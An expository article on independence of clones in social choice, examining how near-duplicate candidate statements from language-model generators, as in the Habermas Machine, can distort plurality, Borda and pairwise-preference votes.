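# Clone independence in votes over near-duplicate statements written by language models

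## How do machine-written statements reach a vote, and what counts as a clone?

A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a copy of an option never changes which position wins. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and its standard definition is from Tideman (1987), *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules*. Tideman's opening example is his own election as class treasurer at age twelve. A girl named Michelle was running against him, so he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes, against 12 for Michelle and 11 for Charlotte.

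Some systems for public deliberation now produce ballots containing copies that nobody added to manipulate the vote. A language model, called the generator, reads what the members of a group think about a question and writes a pool of candidate statements of the group's shared position. A vote then picks one. On older online platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write the statements themselves and react to one another's. In a machine-written pool, every statement may come from the same model working on the same inputs, and one position can easily appear several times in different words.

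### From opinions to a winning statement

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Each group had at most five people.

A session begins with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member writes a short paragraph giving a position and some reasons for it. Members send everything they write to the machine and never talk to one another directly.

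The generator takes these opinions as input. It is a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further for this one task) on statements that participants had rated as high quality. Its output is partly random, so the same opinions yield a different text, or sample, each time it runs. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) give the number of samples as 16 in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*.

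The first vote, over these 16 texts, is simulated. A second model, the reward model, takes a member's written opinion and a candidate statement and predicts how much the member would agree with the statement. Ranking the 16 statements by these predictions gives a simulated ballot for each member. The Schulze rule, which finds a winner from the head-to-head majorities between statements, then uses all the ballots to select one of the 16.

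The machine goes through this procedure four times, reducing 64 samples to four finalists. Each member then ranks the four, and the Schulze rule picks the winner from these real rankings. The members write critiques of the winning statement. The generator uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements. These go through the same kind of selection, and the members rank them again. Finally, each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one. A session on one question takes about 15 minutes.

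The result appears to depend heavily on the voting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later account by several of the machine's builders, cites tests in which the team removed parts of the system one at a time. The simulated election, which consists of the reward model and the aggregation of its predicted rankings, did more than any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed. A distortion in the vote count would therefore affect the part of the system that contributes most to the result.

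According to the same account, the team prevented the generator from proposing the exact same text twice but added no other mechanism for diversity, so paraphrases could enter the pool. There is also some reason to expect the four finalists to resemble one another, because they respond to the same opinions and each won a contest for the approval of the same predicted voters. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, analysed 2,581 sets of rankings from the project, each with five people and four statements. He describes the statements as often very similar and attributes this to their common input.

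Chooi and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's builders used the Schulze rule because it is clone-proof, or independent of clones. The builders' 2026 account defends the broader choice of using rankings and names Schulze as one example of a method for combining them. A predecessor of the machine, from 2022, used the predicted strength of each person's agreement. One version gave every participant's preferences equal weight, and another considered only the most dissenting participant. Tessler and colleagues object that such sums require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and that a participant might gain by overstating a like or dislike. Rankings avoid that comparison, but they don't correct for repeated statements. A clone-proof rule suits the pipeline because how often a position appears among 16 random samples is partly luck, and the rule stops that luck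 from settling the vote, provided that the repeats are clones in the technical sense.

### Rankings, margins and the Condorcet winner

That technical sense rests on a few definitions. A ranking is one voter's ordering of all the statements in the pool from best to worst, without ties. A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings. For two statements x and y, the margin of x over y is

M(x, y) = (number of voters who rank x above y) − (number of voters who rank y above x).

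If four of five voters prefer x to y, the margin of x over y is 4 − 1 = 3, and the margin of y over x is −3. A Condorcet winner is a statement with a positive margin over every other statement. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks x above y above z, a second ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one.

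Take a pool of four statements about the voting age:

- A: "Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote in local elections."
- A′: "The voting age for local elections should come down to 16."
- B: "The voting age should stay at 18 in all elections."
- C: "The country should settle the voting age by referendum."

Five people rank them as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
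| 1 | A | A′ | C | B |
| 2 | A′ | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | A′ | B |
| 4 | A′ | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | C | A | A′ |

The margins of each row's statement over each column's are these:

| | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| A′ | −1 | – | +3 | +1 |
| B | −3 | −3 | – | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | – |

Statement A has a positive margin everywhere in its row and is the Condorcet winner.

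### Clones and independence of clones

In this profile A and A′ are clones. Every voter places them next to each other, at the top (voters 1, 2 and 4), in the middle (voter 3) or at the bottom (voter 5). Tideman defines a clone set as a group of at least two candidates, but not the entire ballot, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or tied with any of them. Voters can rank the members in any order within the set, so A and A′ are clones even though three of the five voters put A above A′ and two do the reverse.

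If x and y are clones and z is any other statement, then every voter who ranks x above z also ranks y above z, and vice versa. The same number of voters therefore rank x above z as rank y above z, so M(x, z) = M(y, z). This is why the rows for A and A′ match in the columns for B and C.

A voting rule is independent of clones if two conditions hold whenever the ballot contains a clone set:

1. A member of the clone set wins if and only if some member of the set still wins after one member has left the ballot.
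2. A candidate outside the clone set wins if and only if that same candidate still wins after any one of the clones has left the ballot.

Under the first condition, removing a clone must not move the win into or out of the set of clones. The second also forbids moving the win from one candidate outside the set to another, so removing a copy of A must not change the winner from B to C. Tideman's class election used plurality, the rule under which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose that Charlotte's voters all ranked Michelle second and Michelle's voters all ranked Charlotte second. The 13 who voted for Tideman ranked him first, so no voter placed him between Michelle and Charlotte, and the two are clones. If Charlotte is removed, her 11 votes pass to Michelle, who beats Tideman by 23 to 13. This breaks both conditions, and one such example is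 enough to show that plurality is not independent of clones.

In the voting-age profile, by contrast, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner meets the conditions. Without A′, A still beats B and C, and without A, A′ beats them by the same margins that A had. But one such profile is little evidence that a rule has the property, which requires the conditions to hold in every profile that contains clones.

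Neither condition determines which clone should win. A rule can elect either A or A′ from the full pool and still be independent of clones. Delemazure mentions a stricter property, composition consistency, that does constrain the choice within the clone set. For candidate statements, independence of clones secures the result for a position but not for a particular wording. This has some practical importance because only one wording is issued in the group's name.

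### Similar texts and similar votes

Tideman's definition of clones depends only on how voters rank the candidates, not on what the candidates are like. Near-duplicates are statements that have almost the same meaning, and one can recognise them from their texts without asking any voters. Near-duplicates can be clones, as A and A′ are in the example, but they need not be, and clones need not be near-duplicates.

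If we replace A′ with H, "Sixteen-year-olds could have the vote in local elections," the new statement differs from A by one word. By any simple count of shared words, H is closer to A than A′ was. A keen supporter of votes at 16 may well rank A first, the referendum (C) second and H third, because a referendum might change the law while "could" commits nobody to anything. A firm opponent may rank B first, then H as harmless, then C as a risk, and A last. Both voters put C between A and H, so the two texts are near-duplicates but not clones, and a clone-proof rule does not guarantee anything about the effect of removing one of them. Changing a number can have the same effect as changing a verb if some voters care about the number.

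Statements with plainly different content can also be clones. Suppose statement D reads, "Schools should teach more about politics before anyone reopens the question of the voting age." D is about the curriculum, while B is about the law. In a pool of A, B, C and D, voters who want no change now might rank B and D in the top two places, in either order, and voters who want a change might rank them in the bottom two. If every voter belongs to one of these groups, B and D are exact clones. A program that looked for similar wording would reasonably keep them separate, because merging them would remove a proposal about schools from the ballot.

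Real votes contain many pairs of the second kind. Delemazure examined 48 figure skating competitions, each with seven to nine judges who ranked between 14 and 30 skaters. In 22 of them, at least one pair of skaters were exact clones, because the judges agreed closely about how good each skater was. He also studied 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often put up several candidates at once. None of these elections contained exact clones, which is unsurprising because each had dozens to thousands of complete rankings. But there were 664 pairs of candidates whom at least 80 per cent of the voters with complete rankings placed next to each other, and in 99.4 per cent of these pairs both candidates came from the same party. Such pairs are near-clones, statements or candidates that most but not all voters rank together. The two candidates in a pair are still different options, presumably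 with different records.

Tideman motivated his definition with a picture in which voters locate candidates in a common space. He wrote that the rankings of clones are consistent with the hypothesis that the clones lie arbitrarily close together in that space, but this consistency doesn't prove that they do. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives*, an entry in a wiki on voting methods, gives a two-voter example. One voter ranks A above B above C, and the other ranks C above B above A, so A and B are clones, and so are B and C. We can't tell from these rankings whether someone added a copy of A, a copy of C, or no copy at all.

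Whether two statements are clones also depends on the other statements in the pool. B and D would no longer be clones if the generator added a statement that some voter ranked between them, even though neither text had changed. Similarly, if the pool contains three paraphrases of one position, a voter may rank the third between the first and the second. The first two are then not a clone pair, but the three together can still be a clone set, which a search that examines only pairs would miss.

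Exact clones are also more likely to arise by chance in a small pool. A ranking of m statements contains m − 1 neighbouring pairs out of m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, a share of 2/m. With four statements, each voter necessarily ranks half of all pairs next to each other, so five people ranking at random would make any given pair exact clones once in 32 times. With 16 statements, the share falls to one in eight and the chance to one in 32,768. An exact clone pair among the Habermas Machine's four finalists may therefore be a coincidence. Coincidence is a poor explanation for such a pair among the 16 samples of the simulated vote, but the condition is also much easier to break there, because any of 14 other statements could land between the two.

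The rankings in the simulated vote are also predictions. Suppose a member regards two paraphrases as the same statement. The reward model might score them at 0.81 and 0.79 for that member and give an unrelated statement 0.80. The predicted ranking then puts the unrelated statement between two texts that the member would have ranked together, and this one ballot is enough to stop them from being exact clones. Tessler and colleagues think it unlikely that any model will ever predict participants' preferences perfectly, so small errors like this should be expected. Texts that are clones in people's own rankings may therefore not be clones in the simulated vote, which decides whether people ever see them.

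## How often do generated statements behave as clones?

### Why a generator repeats itself

A generator that draws its samples independently will repeat positions even if every position is equally likely, because it writes each sample from the same prompt and opinions without reference to earlier samples. Suppose a group's opinions support 16 positions and the generator is equally likely to write any of them. A pool of 16 samples would contain about ten different positions on average, and the chance that it would contain all 16 is 16!/16¹⁶, or about one in 880,000.

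Real generators write some positions more often than others. If a generator writes position i with probability pᵢ, two samples share a position with probability p₁² + p₂² + … . With one position at 60 per cent, one at 20 per cent and four at 5 per cent each, this is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.41. Sixteen samples form 120 pairs, so on average about 49 pairs would share a position. The Habermas Machine's ban on exact repeats would change this very little.

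Some of this repetition is useful, because a group may well care which wording represents it. Tessler and colleagues say the samples explore different wordings and different ways of combining the opinions. They add that the samples should "ideally" span a diverse set of possible group opinions.

Prompting for common ground probably works against that ideal. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Under the standard prompt, an agent sees all the opinions in a deliberation and writes a statement of their common ground. In a simulation, the team instead told each agent to start from its own user's viewpoint, and the pools of statements became two to three times as diverse. These agents also saw the statements already in the pool, so the new instruction may not explain the whole difference.

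Training also affects how varied a model's answers are, though researchers disagree about which stage reduces the variety. A model first learns from a very large body of ordinary text (pretraining), then from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often then from choices between pairs of answers (preference optimisation). One explanation is that the people making those choices tend to favour the answer that was already more probable under the untuned model, even when both answers are equally correct. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preference data does not remove this typicality bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. Afterwards, all the answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of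 the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, though some of those questions may have only one right answer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), however, cites evidence that much of the loss occurs during supervised fine-tuning.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem to pretraining. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it to write metaphors in a fixed format. None of the 30 used the five topics they later tested, yet the model settled on a preferred image for four of the five. The researchers then added a single example with an image the model had not been producing, such as time as a sandwich. The model still wrote that time is a river in 48 per cent of samples, and it adopted none of the implausible images. It needed five to seven copies of such an example to learn an image of this kind,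 whereas one copy was enough to strengthen an image it already favoured.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the Habermas Machine, because none of these studies measured its generator. That generator had extra fine-tuning on highly rated statements, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

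### How alike are open-ended answers?

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) drew ten independent answers from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 open-ended prompts and counted how many differed in meaning. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs sorted the answers, treating two as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different ones on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Small models varied more, with Llama 3.2-1B averaging 6.74. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more diverse than those of most leading models.

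These counts are rough because the classifier agreed with human labels on only 79 per cent of 100 test pairs. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The study still supports the point about independent sampling. When the researchers showed models their earlier answers and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the human writers. The models could produce other answers but seldom did when sampled independently.

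*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of model answers with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for texts that the embedding model represents almost identically and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The team sampled 50 answers to each of 100 queries from each of 25 models. The average similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 for 79 per cent of the combinations of model and query. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of answer pairs were still above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

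A high similarity score doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method for telling ideas apart, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than pairs expressing different ideas.

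The critique weakens two other results more seriously. One is the lowest averages between different models, which are hardly higher than different ideas would produce. The other is Fortier and colleagues' report that most queries score above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, which relied on the same embedding model and on queries from the same collection. Their metaphor experiment is better evidence because it counts ideas directly.

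Schaeffer and colleagues also made a direct count. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, and in 85.1 per cent of the 617 that committed to one metaphor. At the second rate, about 14 answers in a pool of 16 would compare time to a river. The researchers reject the claim by Jiang and colleagues that answers fall into two clusters, and they point out that people, too, have long compared time to a river. But they accept that the answers are concentrated on one idea, with many others appearing rarely. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so these figures are closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

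Unlike the prompt for a metaphor, the prompt for a candidate statement contains several people's opinions. This shared material could make the samples more alike, but it can also be combined in more ways, and these studies don't show which effect is larger.

Low and colleagues studied actual deliberations on Habermolt, but they measured the opinions that agents wrote for individual users, not the candidate statements that the agents ranked.

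| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity within a deliberation | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, from stored notes about the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| On an externally hosted agent | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions in one deliberation opened with the phrase "Technical safety governance is". The externally hosted agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were no more varied. Longer notes about a user didn't make an opinion more distinctive either. Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions may reflect the model's default view of a topic rather than what the agent knows about its user.

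The lower figure for interviews fits that explanation, but it is based on only 33 opinions, and users chose whether to direct their agent this way. The three figures can be compared with the 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas only if the same embedding model produced both, because each model has its own scale.

Similar opinions could still produce clones on such a platform, because they give the statement writers less varied material and because agents with similar opinions will probably rank the statements similarly. This effect should be weaker in the Habermas Machine, where people write the opinions.

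### Clones in the Habermas Machine's rankings

Similar texts are clones only if voters rank them next to each other. In the rankings of the Habermas Machine's four finalists, Delemazure found at least one pair of exact clones in 943 of the 2,581 profiles, or 36.5 per cent. In a simulation of a million random profiles of the same size, with five voters and four statements, the share was 17.3 per cent. In a further 47.3 per cent of the real profiles, an exact clone pair would appear if one voter swapped two neighbouring statements.

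Random rankings would produce nearly the same second figure, so it is less informative than it seems. In a random ranking of four statements, a given pair is adjacent with probability 1/2 and has exactly one statement between its members with probability 1/3. The chance that four of five voters keep the pair together while the fifth puts one statement between them is 5 × (1/2)⁴ × 1/3, or about 10 per cent. Allowing for overlaps among the six pairs, about 48 per cent of random profiles would contain no exact clones but be one swap away from containing them. The real rankings therefore differ from random ones mainly in how often they contain exact clones.

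Random rankings are a weak baseline because people who read the same four statements often agree about which are better. Delemazure notes that in many of the profiles, all voters have the same ranking or close to it. If all five members rank W above X above Y above Z, then each adjacent pair is a pair of exact clones, even if the four statements propose unrelated policies.

Complete unanimity can explain only some of the clones in his totals. The 943 profiles contain 1,240 pairs of exact clones. A unanimous profile contributes three pairs and every other profile contributes at least one, so at most 148 profiles can be unanimous. Near-unanimity is harder to rule out. If four members rank the statements W, X, Y, Z and the fifth ranks them W, Y, X, Z, then X and Y are still exact clones and no other pair is. We can't tell from the totals how many of the remaining profiles are like this.

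Paraphrases therefore formed an exact clone pair on at most 36.5 per cent of these ballots, and probably on fewer. Paraphrases of any kind could have appeared on more than that, since two paraphrases stop being exact clones if even one voter ranks another statement between them. Delemazure's count uses only the rankings, so a better estimate would require comparing the texts of the clone pairs with those of the other pairs on the same ballots. The count also covers only the finalists, not the simulated votes over 16 samples.

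### Positions that never reach the ballot

Repetition has a further cost that doesn't depend on how anyone votes. In a pool of fixed size, each extra paraphrase takes a place that another position could have had. If a generator writes a position with probability p, then n independent samples include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 5 per cent of samples propose something specific, such as a two-year trial of votes at 16 in local elections. The probability that at least one sample proposes the trial is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, with four samples, and 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent, with sixteen. Raising it to 95 per cent takes 59 samples.

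| Share of samples that state the position | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | over 99% |

A voting rule can elect only statements that the generator wrote, so even a clone-proof rule cannot elect a statement of a position that extra copies have kept out of the pool.

The 19 per cent figure applies to a system that shows four samples directly to the voters. The Habermas Machine's 64 samples would very probably include the trial at least once, but only the four winners of the simulated votes reach the group. If the trial appears once among the 16 samples in a vote, it has to beat the other 15 in the predicted rankings. A reward model that underrates specific proposals could remove it every time without the members learning that it had been an option.

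Chooi and colleagues ask whether 16 samples, followed by four finalists, are enough to find common ground. They define "enough" relative to the generator's own output, with a tolerance ε. If every voter prefers some set of statements to the winner, this counts against the winner only when the generator writes statements from that set with a total probability above ε. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a set that the generator produces less than 5 per cent of the time would not count, even if everyone preferred it. Their guarantee therefore protects voters from an unlucky draw more than from a generator that rarely writes what they want. A stricter tolerance requires more samples. The number grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many.

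A larger pool does not necessarily lead to a better winner. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a test of a Habermas-style procedure with pools of 1 to 50 candidates, all written by a small open model, Gemma 2 9B. The researchers scored the winning statements by egalitarian perplexity, which uses a language model's predictions to assess how badly a statement fits the participant it suits least, so lower scores are better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate, 19.61 with 20 and 15.55 with 50. We would expect little improvement if most of the extra candidates were repeats, or if the voting step chose statements for qualities that the score doesn't measure. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

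## How do duplicates change the winner under plurality and Borda?

Repeated texts can make a position win even when most people prefer another position in the pool. Suppose 100 voters are choosing between two positions on the voting age. Statement S is specific: "Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote in local elections from next year." Statement V is vague: "Young people should have more of a say in local decisions." Sixty voters prefer S, and 40 prefer V. With one text for each position, S wins under both plurality and Borda.

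The paraphrases added below are all exact clones, and they don't change anyone's opinion of either position.

### Vote splitting under plurality

Plurality counts only first places, so S beats V by 60 to 40. Now suppose the pool contains two paraphrases of S, S1 and S2, and the 60 supporters divide evenly between them. S1 and S2 receive 30 votes each and V wins with 40, although 60 voters prefer either version of S to V. This is called vote splitting, where a position loses because its clones divide its support. Delemazure notes that such a spoiler effect can be mutual, as it is here, since either version of S would have won without the other.

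V can win even if the supporters of S divide unevenly, as long as both versions get fewer than 40 votes, which covers every split from 21–39 to 39–21. If each of the 60 supporters picked a version at random, V would win about 99 per cent of the time. But if 45 of them preferred S1, S1 would win. Plurality is therefore most likely to fail when supporters see little difference between the paraphrases.

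In Oregon in 1934, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, so the two Republicans split 61 per cent of the votes for the three men. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) opens with this election. The totals don't prove that a single Republican would have won, because some of Dunne's voters may have preferred Martin to Zimmerman. If Dunne had withdrawn and all his voters had chosen between the other two, Zimmerman would have needed just over 62 per cent of them to win. Near-duplicate texts are easier to produce than near-duplicate politicians, and Berker and colleagues give drafts of an organisation's guiding principles as an example.

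In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011) study when a campaigner can make a chosen candidate win by replacing any of the candidates with sets of clones. The campaigner can't control how voters order the clones, and a tie for first place counts as a win. Under plurality, cloning can make a losing candidate win for some ordering of the clones if and only if at least one voter ranks that candidate first. The campaigner replaces each stronger rival with enough clones to bring each clone's votes down to the chosen candidate's total or lower. V has 40 votes to S's 60, so two copies of S are enough. A statement with one supporter out of 100 would need 99 copies of its rival to tie.

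If voters order the clones at random, the campaigner can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired by adding more clones. But success is never guaranteed under plurality, because all the voters might favour the same clone, which would then keep the original candidate's whole vote.

### Teaming under Borda

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. Each voter gives a statement one point for every statement they rank below it. With one text for each position, S has 60 points and V has 40. Now suppose the generator writes the vague position twice, as V1 and V2, and every voter ranks V1 above V2.

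| Voters | Ranking | Points for S | Points for V1 | Points for V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | S, V1, V2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | V1, V2, S | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

V1 wins, although S still beats it by 60 to 40 head to head. This effect is called teaming, where a position wins because its clones raise one another's scores. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) has a similar example, in which one added clone turns a Borda lead of 62 to 38 into a defeat by 124 to 138. It also proves that if at least one voter prefers the loser of a two-candidate Borda election, someone can reverse the result by adding enough inferior clones of the loser.

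The reversal depends on voters agreeing about which paraphrase is better. V1 gets 40 points for its wins over S and one further point from each voter who ranks it above V2. If h voters do so, the scores are

- S: 60 + 60 = 120
- V1: 40 + h
- V2: 40 + (100 − h)

V1 overtakes S only if h is greater than 80, meaning that more than 80 of the 100 voters rank V1 above V2. If the voters divide evenly, h is 50, V1 and V2 have 90 points each, and S wins with 120. Adding V2 gives S another 60 points, because 60 voters rank S above V2. It gives V1 another 100 points if every voter ranks V1 above V2, but only 50 if they divide evenly.

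The same electorate produces different winners depending on which position has two texts and on whether the voters agree about them.

| Pool | Plurality, voters evenly divided over the copies | Plurality, all prefer the same copy | Borda, voters evenly divided over the copies | Borda, all prefer the same copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, V | S wins, 60 to 40 | S wins, 60 to 40 | S wins, 60 to 40 | S wins, 60 to 40 |
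| S1, S2, V | V wins, 40 to 30 and 30 | S1 wins, 60 to 40 | S1 and S2 tie on 110, V has 80 | S1 wins, 160 to 80 |
| S, V1, V2 | S wins, 60 to 20 and 20 | S wins, 60 to 40 | S wins, 120 to 90 and 90 | V1 wins, 140 to 120 |

Plurality can elect the minority position when the majority's supporters split their votes among copies of their own position. Borda can elect it when there are copies of the minority position and all voters rank those copies in the same order.

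More than 80 per cent of people may agree on the order of two texts that mean the same thing, because a ranking without ties makes them choose and they may well choose alike if one version reads more smoothly. Simulated ballots could agree even more closely. If a reward model scores V1 slightly above V2 for every member because of a feature of the prose, all the predicted rankings will put V1 above V2, even if the members themselves would see no difference. The Habermas Machine's simulated vote uses the Schulze rule, but a similar system that used Borda would be vulnerable to this effect.

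Voters don't have to agree on the order of all the copies, either. Suppose the generator writes one good version of V and several clumsy ones. If everyone ranks the good version above the clumsy ones, it gets 100 points for each clumsy one, however the voters order the rest. Elkind and colleagues similarly point out that if every voter ranks one candidate just above a weaker one, and no rival is ranked above the stronger candidate on every ballot, then enough clones of the weaker candidate guarantee that the stronger one wins.

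### When can added clones make a statement win?

Elkind and colleagues find that under Borda, cloning can make a losing candidate win for some ordering of the clones if and only if no rival is ranked above that candidate on every ballot. This condition is weaker than the one for plurality because the candidate doesn't need any first-place votes.

Under Borda, duplication can make a statement win even if every voter ranks it in the middle. If we add statement B, "The voting age should stay at 18 in all elections," and the 60 voters rank S, V, B while the 40 rank B, V, S, then V is everyone's second choice. Under plurality V gets no votes, and copies of it would get none either. Under Borda S wins with 120 points, while V has 100 and B has 80. But if V appears twice and all voters prefer the same version, that version wins with 200 points to 180 for S.

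Guaranteeing a win is harder. If a campaigner copies only the preferred candidate, the worst case is that voters' orderings give each copy about the same number of points, which random ordering tends to do. Elkind and colleagues show that, with an even number of voters, such copying can guarantee a win only if the candidate wins head to head against every rival with a higher Borda score. A further condition ensures that the copies don't lift some other rival past the candidate. V fails the head-to-head test in the original contest because it loses to S by 60 to 40.

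Under Borda, S trails V1 by 120 points to 140 in the pool of S, V1 and V2, but beats it head to head. With three copies of S, at least one copy ties with or beats V1, however the voters order the copies. With four, the best copy has at least 270 points and V1 has 260. In this case, repeating the majority's position offsets the effect of the minority's duplicate. A pool with several copies of every position can therefore be less distorted than a pool with one accidental repeat, but random sampling doesn't ensure that the copies will balance.

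Other simple ballots are also vulnerable:

- **Choosing two favourites.** Elkind and colleagues describe a poll on digital cameras in which 60 per cent of consumers prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony. Everyone votes for two models, so Nikon wins. If Sony has two similar models in the list, its supporters are likely to vote for both, and a Sony wins. The supporters don't have to agree about which Sony is better.
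- **A runoff between the top two.** In an election with 17 voters, candidate c has eight first places and three rivals have three each. The other nine voters all rank c last, so c reaches the runoff and loses. If two clones of c take four first places each, both reach the runoff and one of them must win. A system that sends a few finalists to its members could likewise offer them a choice between versions of one position that most of them reject.
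- **Veto.** Each voter names the worst statement, and the one with the fewest vetoes wins. Without copies, V has 60 vetoes and S has 40. With two copies of V, one of them must have 30 vetoes or fewer, so V wins under every possible ordering. Elkind and colleagues prove that, with enough copies, any losing candidate can win in this way. The clones split a vote here too, but it is a vote against them.

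The veto result matters for groups that choose a statement by asking for objections. If each member can object to only one text, a position can survive when it appears in enough near-duplicates to split the objections among them.

### Crowding: copies that change the result among others

Crowding occurs when clones of one statement change the winner from a second statement to a third. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters and four candidates, here called W, X, Y and Z. Three voters rank them W, X, Y, Z and the fourth ranks them Z, X, Y, W. The Borda scores are 9 for W, 8 for X, 4 for Y and 3 for Z, so W wins.

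Three clones now replace Y. Every voter ranks X above Y, so X gains four points from each of the two additional texts. Only three voters rank W above Y, so W gains three points from each. X wins with 16 points to W's 15, and no copy of Y can score more than 12.

This result doesn't depend on how voters order the copies of Y, so the even division that prevented teaming doesn't prevent it. Either W or X could reasonably be preferred, since three of the four voters prefer W to X, but X is everyone's second preference and the fourth voter ranks W last. The vote put W ahead of X when Y had one text and X ahead of W when Y had three, although every voter ranked all versions of Y below its top two choices.

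Crowding can't happen under plurality, because copies of a losing statement don't change how many first places the other statements get, and no copy can get more first places than the original had. The drawback is that plurality ignores second choices.

### Scores from pairwise comparisons

Some systems show people two texts at a time instead of asking for full rankings, record which one each person prefers, and use those choices to score every text. This is a common step in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that some standard versions of this method implicitly use the Borda count, which "badly violates" independence of clones.

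The usual scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text x has a score r(x) and a person prefers x to y with probability exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))). Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, with a penalty on large scores, called regularisation, to ensure that a solution exists.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study what this procedure does when people disagree with one another. They define the average win rate of a text as the mean, over all texts in the pool, of the share of comparisons that it wins. Their theorem says that, if every pair counts equally, the fitted scores satisfy this equation for every text x:

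observed average win rate of x = c · r(x) + average win rate of x predicted by the scores,

where c is a positive constant that depends on the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side rises with r(x), and it rises in the same way for every text in the pool. A text with a higher observed average must therefore have a higher score, so the regularised fit orders texts by their average win rates. Procaccia and colleagues credit this result about the order to earlier work by Siththaranjan and others, and they add the equation.

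A text's average win rate is its Borda score divided by the maximum possible score. In the pool of S, V1 and V2, with everyone preferring V1 to V2, V1 wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with S and all of its comparisons with V2, so it averages (0.40 + 1.00)/2 = 0.70. S wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each vague text, so it averages 0.60. The corresponding Borda totals are 140 and 120 out of 200. (Procaccia and colleagues also count a comparison of each text with itself as half a win, which changes the averages to 0.633 and 0.567 but not the order.) The fit therefore scores V1 above S. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't change this order, because the shares are already exact.

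A score of this kind depends on which other texts are in the pool. If the pool contains many weak versions of V, V's wins over them count as evidence of its quality, even though those wins don't show whether people prefer V to S.

However, people comparing two near-identical texts may choose almost at random, as the Bradley–Terry model implies for texts of nearly equal value. V1 and V2 would then average 0.45 each, and S would keep its lead with 0.60. Even so, a copy can still change the winner in other cases. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population with three types of people and three alternatives, in which a has the highest total win rate, 1.59 against 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. They then add an exact copy of c, which ties with the original in direct comparisons. Because b beats c 64 per cent of the time and a beats c only 45 per cent of the time, b gains more from the copy and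 takes the lead by 2.14 to 2.04.

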